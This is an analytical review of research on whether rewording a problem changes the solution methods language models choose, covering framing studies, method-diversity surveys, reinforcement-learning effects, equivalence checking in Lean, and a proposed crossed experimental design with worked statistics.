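The models responded differently when the prompt included the academic role. Claude Sonnet 4 chose matrix multiplication for the Fibonacci task and passed every test. GPT-5 tried the same method in four of five runs and failed each time, while Gemini 3 Flash used the slow method that recalculates everything. With only five runs per model, the exact shares are uncertain, but differences this large look like model-specific responses to the role. Naming the algorithm in the prompt controlled the choice most reliably, so the models could usually use a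 particular method when told to.

In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) retold programming problems as stories and gave them to 11 models. They report that the stories made models more likely to pick the correct algorithm, and that a story in an unsuitable genre lowered performance. This is close to a test of framing, but it has a serious flaw for that purpose. The rewriting model first chose which of eight kinds of algorithm best suited the problem, then wrote the story around that choice. The solver may therefore have picked up a hint about the algorithm rather than responded to the story as such. For the open models, any such hint came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was often the stronger programmer. Stories from a writer who had not chosen an algorithm would separate the two explanations.

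The clearest example of a rewritten statement changing a program's method is the list-and-tuple case from Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini modified a list when the problem was worded as a command and built a new one when it was worded as a question. In both cases the code did what the sentence described. But the command may not have made clear whether to keep the original list, in which case the rewrite also clarified the task. The model ran only once on each version, so the change might not recur in other runs.

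### Fixation on a familiar method

If models stick to familiar methods as Luchins's participants did, rewording a problem may not change the method they use. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 sums. Half had a shortcut, as in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where a solver can cancel the sevens and add 5 + 9 to get 14. The rest had none, as in 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the solver has to add the three numbers on the left and subtract 3. Two Llama models and GPT-4o solved each kind on its own and after examples of the other kind.

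The earlier examples made no difference to the number of steps in correct solutions. Models took one step when they answered directly and three when they reasoned step by step, whether or not the sum had a shortcut. Haq and colleagues take the three steps as a sign that step-by-step reasoning brings on a mental set. A simpler explanation is that models write more when they have to write out their reasoning. The number of steps also doesn't show which method a model used, because the shortcut can itself take three steps: cancel the sevens, add 5 and 9, and state the answer.

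*MedEinst* (2026) reports fixation in medical diagnosis. Models often kept to a familiar diagnosis when subtle evidence pointed to another one. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this error 60.9% of the time despite doing well on the ordinary cases, and larger models were no better at avoiding it. These cases are the opposite of a paraphrase set, since the description stays much the same while the right answer changes. They show that a familiar pattern can override details of a problem, which makes fixation on a method more plausible but does not test for it.

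A much larger survey found similar results. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) examined about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and found that models most often start building a solution before they have worked out what the problem involves. The researchers suggest that models apply the procedures they have without adjusting them to the problem. If so, the first few words of a problem might strongly influence the method, or a model might use its habitual method regardless of the wording. The survey did not vary the wording, so its results cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

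### Giving models the two-strategy problems

None of these experiments used problems like the hotel and painting-class pair, which would make a cleaner test. An experimenter could run several current models many times on new stories of both kinds. The solutions would be easy to sort, because only the three-step method uses the first part of the total (the 5 in the original pair). In separate runs, the experimenter would tell the models to use a single subtraction, to check that they can solve either kind of story that way. Running the duration problems in both English and Greek would test Gros and colleagues' prediction about language on models.

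## Which methods models prefer when the wording stays the same

Researchers have more often collected model solutions to problems exactly as a competition or textbook printed them. These solutions can show which methods models use and how models differ from people or from each other. But every solver sees only one version of each problem, so researchers cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from the wording.

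### Model and human solutions to the same problems

The largest of these surveys, in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, covers 4,895 problems, mostly from competitions. Each has one solution by a person and one by an unnamed language model. Combinatorics, number theory and algebra each make up about 24% of the problems, and geometry makes up 20%.

A language model read each solution and listed the strategies that would help most with similar problems. Matching rules then sorted the strategies into 30 categories. Ten are geometric, such as angle chasing, similar triangles, coordinates and vectors. Six are algebraic, five cover counting and probability, and four are methods for whole numbers, such as working with remainders or prime factors. The last five are general forms of argument, such as induction, contradiction and splitting into cases.

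The two sets of solutions differed moderately overall. People relied more on symmetry, angle chasing, invariants (quantities that stay fixed while other things change) and auxiliary constructions (extra points or lines that reveal a hidden relation). The model relied more on algebraic manipulation, coordinates and equations. The difference was largest in geometry, where people favoured constructions and relations within the figure, while the model disproportionately turned the figure into coordinates. Their solutions were much more similar in algebra and number theory. The researchers think this is because work in those subjects is mostly symbolic whoever does it.

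The categories describe parts of a solution, which are not quite the same as the whole method. One problem in the paper asks for the perimeter of a square inscribed in a circle of radius 1. A strategy taken from human solutions uses the equality of the diagonal and the diameter, and one taken from model solutions uses the formula "perimeter = 4 × side". The obvious solution needs both. The diagonal is 2, so the side is 2/√2 = √2 and the perimeter is 4√2. Two solvers could therefore use the same method but receive different labels if their solutions stressed different steps. This probably matters less for the geometry result, since setting up coordinates usually changes the whole solution.

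### The range of methods four models can find

That survey has only one model-written solution per problem, so it can't be used to compare models. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They took 80 problems from American school competitions and identified 217 methods in the solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They asked each model to solve every problem by as many distinct methods as it could. The table gives the share of the human methods each model found.

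| Subject | Human methods | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek | Claude | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37 | 78% | 68% | 68% | 73% | 97% |
| Probability | 39 | 79% | 72% | 64% | 54% | 82% |
| Number theory | 45 | 69% | 62% | 64% | 42% | 82% |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 58% | 49% | 53% | 40% | 74% |
| Geometry | 53 | 64% | 53% | 49% | 30% | 72% |
| All | 217 | 69% | 60% | 59% | 46% | 81% |

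Yang and colleagues conclude that the models can use fewer methods than people can. But the 217 methods come from a whole community, whose members have reason to post a solution mainly when it differs from those already there. A single strong competitor asked for every method they could think of might well do worse than Gemini, so it is fairer to compare the models with each other.

Claude stands out most, finding more of the human algebra methods than GPT or DeepSeek but by far the fewest in geometry. Accuracy explains part of the geometry shortfall, because a method counted only if the solution was valid. Claude solved all 16 geometry problems when asked for one solution, but got no correct answer on four of them when asked for several. Those four account for 13 of the 53 human geometry methods. On the other twelve, Claude found 16 of 40 methods (40%), which is still low. Some of the gap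 may also reflect the settings, because the researchers left many at each provider's default and did not give the models equal room to reason.

The models also produced 50 valid methods that were not in the human collection, 20 of them in combinatorics and 16 in probability. Most came from a single model. Gemini contributed most of the combinatorics methods, and DeepSeek contributed most of the four in number theory.

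In one probability problem, Jerry starts at 0 on a number line and tosses a fair coin eight times, moving up one for heads and down one for tails. The question is how likely he is to reach 4 at some point. One human solution sorts the 256 possible sequences by their number of heads and finds 37 + 8 + 1 = 46 that reach 4. Gemini used the reflection principle. If a path touches 4 and ends below it, reversing every step after the first touch gives a path that ends above 4, so there are equally many of each kind. One path ends at 8, eight end at 6 and 28 end at exactly 4, so 2 × (1 + 8) + 28 = 46 paths reach 4. DeepSeek built a table of how many sequences succeed from each position with each number of tosses left. All three methods give 46/256 = 23/128.

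Yang and colleagues repeated the request twice on 20 of the problems, four from each subject, to see how much the results depended on a single run. People had 55 methods for these 20 problems. The table gives the number that each model had found by the end of each run.

| Model | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 36 | 38 |
| GPT | 28 | 34 | 35 |
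| Claude | 25 | 27 | 30 |

Gemini's lead over DeepSeek shrank from seven methods to one with more runs, so the ranking after a single run is partly luck, although Claude stayed last throughout. Each additional run also found fewer new methods, and after three runs even Gemini had found only 71% of the human methods.

These figures show the range of methods a model can produce, not which one it prefers. Yang and colleagues also asked each model for a single solution to every problem, with a summary of the method, but they used those 320 responses to measure accuracy. Labelling the responses by method would give a first indication of which methods current models choose when none is specified.

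### How training narrows the choice

Lee and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning on mathematics affects which methods a model prefers. In this stage of training, a model attempts each problem several times, a checker marks the final answers, and the training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, this way for 100 steps. Before and after the training, they sampled up to 64 correct solutions to each of 150 problems and had GPT-5.2 group them by approach.

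They then calculated how many different approaches one would expect to see in 16 correct solutions:

expected number = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

Here M is the number of correct solutions, nᵢ is the number that use approach i, and the sum is over all approaches. The fraction is the chance that 16 solutions picked at random include none that use approach i. If 64 solutions split evenly between two approaches, the expected number of approaches in a set of 16 is 2.00. If they split 60 to 4, it is 1.69, because a set of 16 often includes no solution that uses the rarer approach. The measure can therefore fall even when every approach is still in use.

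The expected number fell from 2.30 to 1.79 for the 3B model and from 1.96 to 1.76 for the 7B model. Accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems rose from 15% to 28% for the 3B model and from 19% to 37% for the 7B model. The 3B model's fall seems reliable. Its expected number averaged 1.71 over three training runs with different random seeds and was 1.45 after a run of 200 steps. It also fell, from 2.13 to 1.79, when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge. The 7B model's fall is smaller, and the researchers did not repeat its training with other seeds.

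They also tried three training methods that reward variety, as measured by embeddings, wording or equations. All three left both models using fewer approaches than before training. With the method that rewarded varied wording, 81% of the gain in textual variety between steps 25 and 100 came from solutions that shared an approach, so the model had mostly learned to write up the same approach in more ways.

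The problem statements were the same before and after training, so their wording cannot explain the change. This is the best evidence in these surveys that a model's choice of method depends on something in the model. Reinforcement learning probably strengthens some mild preferences from an earlier stage, since methods that already succeed tend to earn the most reward. The two models also differed before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages must matter too.

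However, Lee and colleagues counted the approaches without reporting which ones remained. It is therefore unclear whether two companies that train their models this way would end up with models that prefer the same method. For anyone who consults several evaluators, this matters more than the number of approaches.

### Telling a model which method to use

A model that rarely uses a method may be unable to use it, or may tend to use another. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* with logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. In one puzzle, A says that if C is truthful then B is a liar, B says that A is truthful if and only if C is a liar, and C says that A is truthful.

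In supposition following, a solver supposes that C is truthful, follows the consequences and checks for contradictions, then does the same supposing that C is a liar. A solver can also build a chain of deductions without supposing anything. C's statement means that A and C are of the same type, so B's statement is false and B is a liar. A's statement is therefore true, so A and C are both truthful. The researchers also defined a compound strategy, which repeatedly derives and combines intermediate conclusions, and a concatenation strategy, which merges several statements into one.

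Researchers gave puzzles to two small open models, Phi-4 and R1-Distill, with and without instructions to use a particular strategy. They labelled 100 responses to each prompt by hand, and a response could count under more than one strategy.

| Strategy | Phi-4, no instruction | Phi-4, told to use it | R1-Distill, no instruction | R1-Distill, told to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88% | 99% | 64% | 81% |
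| Chain construction | 12% | 61% | 11% | 53% |
| Compound | 12% | 81% | 34% | 78% |
| Concatenation | 17% | 55% | 2% | 32% |

Every instruction to use a strategy increased its use, usually by a lot, so how rarely a model uses a strategy is a poor guide to whether it can. But models did not always comply, and R1-Distill followed the instruction to concatenate in only a third of its responses.

Models may sometimes appear to comply when only their vocabulary has changed. Under the labelling guidelines, words such as "suppose" and "link" count as strong signs of a strategy, and a model may repeat such words from its instructions without changing how it reasons.

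Accuracy barely changed across the five prompts. Phi-4 solved between 45% and 49% of the puzzles, and R1-Distill solved between 61% and 63%. But if the labels are even roughly right, the instructions changed the models' methods considerably.

Both models favoured supposition when not steered toward a method. That may be a habit they share, or it may come from the puzzles, since a natural way to test a statement by someone who might be lying is to suppose that it is true. Not all older models favoured supposition on puzzles of this kind. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Mondorf and Plank in which Zephyr-7B mostly used supposition (60% of cases), while Llama-2-70B favoured chains of deductions (50%).

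*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* compares newer models by giving them one strategy at a time as a hint and recording how often their answers were right. The strategies most common in successful solutions were often not the ones that helped most as hints. This mismatch was smaller in stronger models, at 0.173 for GPT-5.1 compared with 0.238 for R1-Distill, on a scale where 0 means that how often strategies were used exactly matched how much they helped.

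Mostly the same strategies helped different models. The rank correlation averaged 0.84 between models from the same series and 0.76 between models from different developers' series. So models from different companies may have similar strengths, and models from the same series may be slightly more alike. But a hint counted as successful whenever the answer was right, even if the model hadn't used the hint, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

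### Preference or response to the wording

A model might solve 80% of a set of problems with algebra only because they are printed as equations, which could lead most solvers to use algebra. Giving several solvers the same problem statements helps separate a model's own preference from the effect of the wording. Any effect shared by all the solvers cancels when one solver's percentage is subtracted from another's.

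Any difference in how the solvers respond to that wording does not cancel:

gap between A and B on one wording = difference in preference + difference in response to that wording

Suppose model A chooses the chair first in 90 of 100 runs on the committee problem, and model B does so in 70. The gap could be a difference in preference, or it could come entirely from A's stronger response to the wording. A survey that uses only the committee statement would produce the same numbers in both cases.

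Averaging over thousands of problems tends to cancel out a model's reactions to the quirks of individual problem statements, but not its reactions to features the statements share. For example, competition problems are terse and formal, and a model may favour algebra in that style but not in everyday language. A survey of published competition problems can therefore report a model's average preference for those wordings, but the preference may not hold for others.

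The geometry result comes closest to avoiding this difficulty. The model used coordinates more than people did, even though a problem about triangles and circles should, if anything, encourage geometric methods. A general pull of the wording towards algebra would not explain that. But the result compares one model with people, who draw figures and often write solutions to be elegant or instructive. Other models may also favour coordinates, in which case the result would not show how one evaluator differs from another.

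Apparent preferences may also come from memorisation. Yang and colleagues point out that the competition problems and their solutions are online and may be in the models' training data. A model trained on many copies of a solution may reproduce its method when the problem appears in familiar wording, and use a different method when the wording is unfamiliar.

Reinforcement learning could create a similar dependence. Lee and colleagues trained their models on problems in the published wording, so the models may have learned to use certain methods on problems worded in a certain way. This tendency could differ between companies' models, but it might disappear if someone reworded the problem.

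## How to reword a problem without changing the mathematics

To test whether rewording a problem changes the method a model uses, an experimenter needs several versions that differ only in wording. These versions are hard to write because the words of a problem can contain part of its solution.

### What has to stay the same

Every version of a problem must have the same answer, in the same form. In the coin version of the 32 problem, the expected number of heads is 2, so the question asks for 16 times that number. A small slip in wording can change the answer. If a rewrite of the committee problem drops the words "from among its members", any of the four people can chair any of the 16 possible groups, and the answer doubles to 64.

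The statements must also give the same information. A cube version that mentioned the 16 corners would save only some solvers a step.

Any method that is valid for one wording of a problem should be valid for the others. In principle it always is, because a solver can translate one wording into another, but in practice the translation may be so hard to see that nobody makes it. It is therefore more useful to test whether a model can complete the method from each wording when told to use it.

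Rewording should change the work each solution method requires as little as possible, which is the hardest condition to meet. The cancer-screening problem fails it because the version with counts already includes the product of 1% and 80%. A solver who wants the shortest calculation will therefore work differently on the two versions, regardless of the wording.

### Four degrees of change

A restatement can change the notation, the sentences, the branch of mathematics the vocabulary comes from, or the objects themselves. Each row of the table shows one of these changes, and the answer to every version is 32.

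| What changes | Statement | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | Find the sum of k·C(4,k) for k from 0 to 4. | Find C(4,1) + 2·C(4,2) + 3·C(4,3) + 4·C(4,4). |
| Sentence wording | In how many ways can four people form a committee of any size and give it a chair from among its members? | Four people are forming a committee. It can have any number of members, one of whom will be its chair. How many outcomes are possible? |
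| Branch vocabulary | How many edges does a four-dimensional cube have? | How many pairs of four-digit strings of 0s and 1s differ in exactly one digit? |
| Objects | The committee statement above | In how many ways can a customer choose any number of toppings from a list of four and double one of them? |

A change of notation can affect the method, at least in children. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) gave Italian third and fifth graders subtractions written either on one line or in columns. They expected columns to encourage the right-to-left written method taught at school (for 45 − 29, 15 − 9 = 6, then 3 − 2 = 1), and a single line to encourage splitting the numbers into tens and units (for 64 − 12, 60 − 10 = 50 and 4 − 2 = 2). In two studies with about 160 children each, the strategies varied with the layout.

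Rewording a sentence can reveal a solution method even when the change looks harmless. "Four people elect a chair, who then invites any number of the others to join a committee" involves the same people and has the same answer as the original, but it also describes the chair-first solution. The cube restatement in the table changes every noun, yet it hints less at a method because it only replaces "corner" and "edge" with their definitions. The four degrees therefore describe how much the text changes, which is a poor guide to how strongly it hints at a method.

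When the objects change, the one-to-one correspondence between the old and new versions should be simple and work for any size of problem. The existence of a correspondence is not enough, because any two collections of 32 things can be paired off somehow. Matching people to toppings and the chair to the doubled topping works as well for ten people as for four.

Variants that change a problem's numbers help to detect memorised answers, but they cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the size of the numbers can also change the method people use. For example, Nath and colleagues kept the story of George's bus ride but changed the speeds to 10 and 2 miles per hour and the time to five hours, and called the result an isomorph. These changes moved the answer from 360/23 miles to 25/3 miles and made the fractions easier to add.

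### When the restatement has done part of the solving

To turn the algebraic sum into the committee problem, someone has to notice that C(4,k) counts the committees with k members and that the factor k counts the possible chairs of each committee. The same observation is a step in one solution of the sum, in which the solver then counts the committees by choosing the chair first. A solver who is given the committee wording doesn't have to work out this step.

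The same thing happens in the other direction, since whoever turns the committee problem into the sum has already sorted the committees by size. The next table shows what a solver must notice in each statement before starting either method.

| Statement | To pick one item first and leave the rest free | To add up the cases size by size |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | k·C(4,k) counts committees of size k with a chair | Nothing |
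| Committee | Nothing | C(4,k) committees have k members and k possible chairs |
| Coins | Each coin lands heads in 8 of the 16 outcomes | C(4,k) of the 16 outcomes have k heads |
| Cube | Each edge changes one digit and fixes the other three | A corner with k ones has k edges leading to corners with k − 1 ones |

Suppose a model chooses the chair first when given the committee statement and adds up the terms when given the sum. The word "chair" may have prompted a familiar argument, or the model may have used whichever method required less work from each starting point. In the second case, the model responded to a difference in the mathematical work, so the experiment reveals little about its sensitivity to language.

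This difficulty probably has no complete solution. Pairs such as committees and toppings avoid it, because translating one into the other doesn't help solve the problem, but their framing is also almost the same. Translating between algebra, probability and geometry usually requires some mathematics. An experimenter can include both kinds of pair and give more weight to the closely matched pairs when deciding whether wording alone changes the solution method.

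### The checks researchers have used

Zhang and colleagues, who used rewrites to study accuracy, set the most explicit rules for them. A rewrite had to keep the original's facts, assumptions, constraints and goal, have the same acceptable answers in the same format, and reveal nothing that could be learned only by solving the problem. A program checked for obvious faults such as missing numbers and changed units. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with the original, and people checked a sample.

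Two annotators also judged 240 rewrites independently. They agreed on 95% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.82, which two annotators would reach if each rejected about 10% of the rewrites, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each would then have rejected about 24. They disagreed on 12, so both must have rejected the same 18 or so, even though the researchers describe all 240 as validated. For typed reformulations, which present a problem as a different kind of task, the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 22%.

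Some of the accuracy changes that Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore come from rewrites that changed the task. In one of their examples, the rewrite turned a question about how a typical person would judge a cause into a policy-style evaluation and added detail about the scenario, which arguably breaks their own rules. GPT-4o-mini answered the original correctly but got the rewrite wrong.

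Agreement was weakest on concept reductions, which remove the story and make the problem more symbolic. The annotators agreed on 91% of these, but kappa was only 0.34. The researchers correctly explain that illegal rewrites were rare, which makes chance agreement high. But the figures also imply that at least one annotator rejected about nine of the 80 concept reductions, while both rejected only about two. This matters for experiments on framing because, of the three kinds of rewrite, concept reduction is the most like changing everyday language to algebra.

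The rules also allowed a rewrite to change the solution method. That was reasonable in a study of accuracy, but it makes the rewrites unsuitable for measuring which method a model prefers. The clearest case is decomposition, which adds subgoals. A decomposed committee problem might have the solver count the committees of each size, count the possible chairs for each committee, and combine the results. This adds no facts and reveals no intermediate answers, so it would satisfy all four conditions. But a model that follows the subgoals will add up the cases by committee size because the problem lists those steps. Its solution shows that it can use this method, but not whether it would have chosen the method without the subgoals.

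In an experiment on framing, every version of the problem should keep the same mathematics, and none should list steps, name a technique or introduce a quantity that only one solution method uses.

Jawandhia and colleagues write that the classical, coordinate and vector versions of their geometry problems preserve the solution paths as well as the constraints. A panel of experts reviewed the versions for correctness, matching meaning and a single answer, but none of these criteria guarantees that the paths are the same. The researchers themselves count one operation for the right triangle in classical form and 19 in vector form, which suggests that the paths differ.

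The story and equation versions used by Nath and colleagues also require different amounts of work, because a solver given the story must first construct the equation. None of these checks measured how much work each method took with each wording.

### Requiring each method under each wording

Psychologists can measure that work with the choice/no-choice method, which amounts to a forced-method test. Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, asked people aged about 20 and 70 to multiply large numbers in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. In one condition, people chose a method for each problem. In the others, they had to use one method throughout.

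The forced conditions are necessary because people who choose their own method may do only the easy problems in their heads, which would make mental arithmetic look more accurate than it is. Making everyone use every method on the same problems removes this bias.

Siegler and Lemaire found that the speed and accuracy of each method on a problem best predicted how often people chose it, and that features of the problem had a separate influence. Similarly, an experiment on wording tests whether rewording a problem changes the choice of method more than the work saved by switching would explain.

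With a language model, the experimenter would tell it to use each route under each wording, then record how often it succeeds and how long its solutions are. These invented results show how to read such a test:

| Statement | Chair first, when told to | Size by size, when told to |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 99% correct, 80 words | 98% correct, 150 words |
| Toppings | 99% correct, 80 words | 98% correct, 150 words |
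| Sum | 97% correct, 170 words | 99% correct, 60 words |

The model can complete both routes from all three statements, but the chair-first route is shorter for the committee and longer for the sum, so the model might switch routes between those two statements simply to save work. For toppings, the matching route is to pick the doubled topping first. The committee and toppings statements require the same work, so if the model chose different routes for them, the wording would be a much more likely cause.

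The experimenter also has to check that the model used the required route. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* includes such a check in a test of recent models on 382 competition problems. The researchers told each model to use a particular technique taken from human solutions. An attempt succeeded only if the solution was correct and a model judge found that it used the technique meaningfully. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* had no such check, so its results do not show which routes the models could use. Neither study repeated its test across different wordings of a problem.

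A forced-method test has its own weaknesses. Each statement needs its own instruction, because "Choose the chair first" makes no sense to someone counting the edges of a cube, and some instructions will be clearer than others. An instruction can also give away the insight that the experimenter wants to measure. For example, telling a model to read the sum as a count of committees supplies the hard part of the translation. The test is therefore better at measuring how hard a method is to carry out than how hard it is to find. If two statements fail the test, their routes require unequal work, but if they pass, one route may still be harder to find than the other.

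Caviola and colleagues mention another criticism, that the design limits people to a few methods and may leave out the best one. A model might use neither route in the table and instead recall the formula n·2ⁿ⁻¹. An initial round with a free choice of method would help find such alternatives.

### Proving that two statements are equivalent

A computer can check part of the equivalence between two wordings of a problem. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can verify. If both wordings have Lean versions, software can try to prove that each version implies the other. *ProofBridge* (2025) uses this method to judge translations into Lean. It describes comparing two formal theorems as manageable, but says that directly measuring whether a formal theorem matches one in ordinary language is an unsolved challenge.

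Lean also has a stricter test, definitional equality, which two expressions pass if they reduce to the same form when Lean computes them. It is too strict for paraphrases. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 are the same statement by this test, but x + y = z and y + x = z are different ones.

Logical equivalence, by contrast, is too loose a test. Any two proved statements imply each other, because a proof of the second can ignore the first. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Lean now has proofs of both 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, so it can certify that they are equivalent. It could likewise certify that "a four-dimensional cube has 32 edges" is equivalent to "5 is a prime number".

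Yu and colleagues tested BEq+, an existing checker that restricts how the software may search for a proof, on 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements. It wrongly accepted 94% to 96% of the pairs as equivalent. A stronger prover makes this error more likely because it can prove more unrelated statements.

Their own checker compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions, using one matching of the variables throughout. If the statements are equations without assumptions, each side must equal a side of the other equation. The checker accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs, but of the 787 pairs that reviewers considered faithful versions of the same statement, it certified only 57% to 59% as equivalent and about 32% as not equivalent.

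This rule is still too loose for a problem with a numerical answer. It would match "the sum of k·C(4,k) is 32" with "30 + 2 is 32", because Lean can prove that both left-hand sides equal 32.

Li and colleagues require a chain of restricted steps from each statement to the other. A step can rearrange the logic, rewrite part of the statement with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, change a variable, or weaken the statement in a simple way. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs without this restriction, Lean accepted both directions for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, but an audit of the steps rejected all 45. With a prompt that asked for faithful proofs, the audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and still no non-equivalent pairs.

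Those results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers had relabelled the 104 pairs from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they reviewed most of these pairs because their own programs had not accepted them. But people made the final decisions, and Li and colleagues' separate search program also outperformed BEq+ under the original labels.

Some rewrites that count as equivalent can do part of the solution, which is a problem for experiments on which solution method a model uses. For example, if the library contains the identity k·C(n,k) = n·C(n−1,k−1), an equivalence check could accept a version of the problem whose sum has been rewritten with it, even though that rewrite is the main step of the algebraic solution. This is acceptable when checking a translation, but an experiment on wording has to exclude such rewrites.

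A Lean version also leaves out most of what the experiment varies. The original committee statement and the one in which the chair invites the others could have identical Lean versions, since the formula need not include the order of events in the story. Formal checking is useful for catching a dropped condition or a change from natural numbers to integers, but it cannot detect wording that hints at a method.

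### Who writes the paraphrases

Writing hundreds of paraphrases by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model. This risks bias if they then test the same model or a closely related one. Jawandhia and colleagues drafted their geometry variants with Gemini Pro and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they acknowledge the possible contamination.

Tests written by a model tend to favour that model. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this, mainly in machine translation, in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Models gained an advantage from writing the test material and another from judging the answers, and together these were large enough that each model ranked itself first. Telling the models to vary the material did not remove the bias, because each model's texts still shared its style. More diverse source texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) also measured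 this bias and found that some models scored lower than expected on tests written by models, so the effect does not always help the model taking the test.

These studies measured scores, and bias in the choice of solution method could take a different form. Suppose a model that tends to use coordinates writes the "geometric" version of a problem. It might place one corner at the left end of a horizontal base, which makes coordinates convenient for every solver. The writing model's habit would then look like an effect of geometric wording on all models. If the writing model also responded more strongly than the others to its own phrasing, that would look like an effect of wording specific to that model.

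People can write the paraphrases for a small experiment. In a larger one, several models could each write every framing of every problem, without solving it first, and the experimenter could leave out each model's own paraphrases when testing that model. Comparing the results with and without those paraphrases would show how much a model is affected by having written the wording itself. Models from different companies may still share habits of phrasing, so a set written by people would still be useful for comparison.

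## How to separate a model's own preference from the effect of the wording

A model that solves a problem with algebra may prefer algebra, or it may be responding to algebraic wording. An experimenter can tell these apart by giving several models the same paraphrases of a problem and comparing how often each model uses each method under each wording.

### Every model solves every wording

In a crossed design, every model solves every wording of every problem several times. Suppose an experiment uses three models and two framings, algebraic and verbal, with three paraphrases in each framing and five runs of each paraphrase per model. One problem then produces 3 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 90 solutions, and 100 problems produce 9,000.

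All of these repetitions are necessary. With only one model, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a response to the wording was general or specific to that model. With one paraphrase per framing, an apparent effect of algebraic framing might come from a single phrase, such as "find the sum". With one run, a difference between two wordings might be chance. In their geometry experiment, Jawandhia and colleagues wrote each form in only one way and ran it once, so we can't tell from their data whether a model responded to the form or the phrasing, or whether it would do so again.

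Each problem needs to be solvable by several methods, and its wordings need to pass the equivalence checks. Each run should also start in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier solutions are not in its context.

### A formula for the choice of route

Statisticians often describe a choice among several options with a multinomial logit. It takes one route as a reference and describes how likely each other route r is in comparison:

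log(P(r) / P(reference)) = problem + wording + model + model-by-wording

Each route has its own values for these four terms. The problem term is large when the mathematics favours the route, for example because it is the only short solution. The wording term is the wording effect, and the model term is the model's preference. The last term, the model-specific wording effect, is whatever the other three don't explain.

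The model terms average to zero across the models tested, so a preference for algebra means only that a model uses algebra more than the others do on average.

The formula works with odds because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A wording can't add 30 percentage points to the probability of a route that a model already takes 90% of the time, but it can always multiply the odds. The experimenter converts the totals back to probabilities by exponentiating each route's total (zero for the reference) and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

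A real analysis also needs a term for the individual paraphrase within a framing and a term that lets a model's preference vary from problem to problem. The second is needed because a model may favour algebra for sequences but not for triangles, and omitting it makes the estimated preferences look more certain than they are.

The terms also require route categories, such as "algebraic", that mean the same thing in every problem. If each problem has its own routes, as in Yang and colleagues' competition problems, the experimenter can fit the formula to one problem at a time.

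### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the chance that each of three models solves one problem algebraically. All other methods are counted together as a single alternative.

| | Algebraic wording | Verbal wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

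Plain probabilities are the easiest place to start. The overall average is 0.65. The algebraic wording adds 0.25 and the verbal wording subtracts 0.25. Model 1 is 0.05 below the overall average, Model 2 is 0.15 below it and Model 3 is 0.20 above it. The predicted value for Model 1 under the algebraic wording is therefore 0.65 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.85. The actual value is 0.90, and the difference of 0.05 is the model-specific effect. This effect is ±0.05 in all four cells for Models 1 and 2, and ±0.10 in both cells for Model 3.

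Squaring each part and adding over the six cells shows how much of the variation it accounts for:

| Part | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 6 × 0.25² = 0.375 | 70% |
| Model | 2 × (0.05² + 0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.130 | 24% |
| Model-by-wording | 4 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.10² = 0.030 | 6% |

Most of the variation comes from the wording. Model 3 has the strongest preference for algebra. The verbal wording reduces the use of algebra by 60 percentage points in Models 1 and 2, but by only 30 in Model 3.

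Whether Model 3 responds less to the wording than Model 1 depends on the scale used to measure the response. Moving from the verbal to the algebraic wording takes Model 1's odds of using algebra from 3:7 to 9:1, a factor of 21. If Model 3's true rate under the algebraic wording were 98% instead of 100%, its odds would go from 7:3 to 49:1, also a factor of 21. The two models would then respond equally on the logit scale, and Model 3's change in percentage points would be smaller only because it had less room to rise. A model with a true rate of 98% uses algebra in all of 20 runs about two thirds of the time, so a recorded rate of 100% doesn't rule this out.

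Reporting both odds and probabilities is sensible. Odds are better for comparing how strongly models respond to wording, but how often two evaluators end up with the same method depends on the probabilities.

### Testing whether shared wording causes agreement

Someone who relies on several evaluators mainly wants to know how much of their agreement comes from reading the same wording. Readers can work this out for Models 1 and 2 from the table above.

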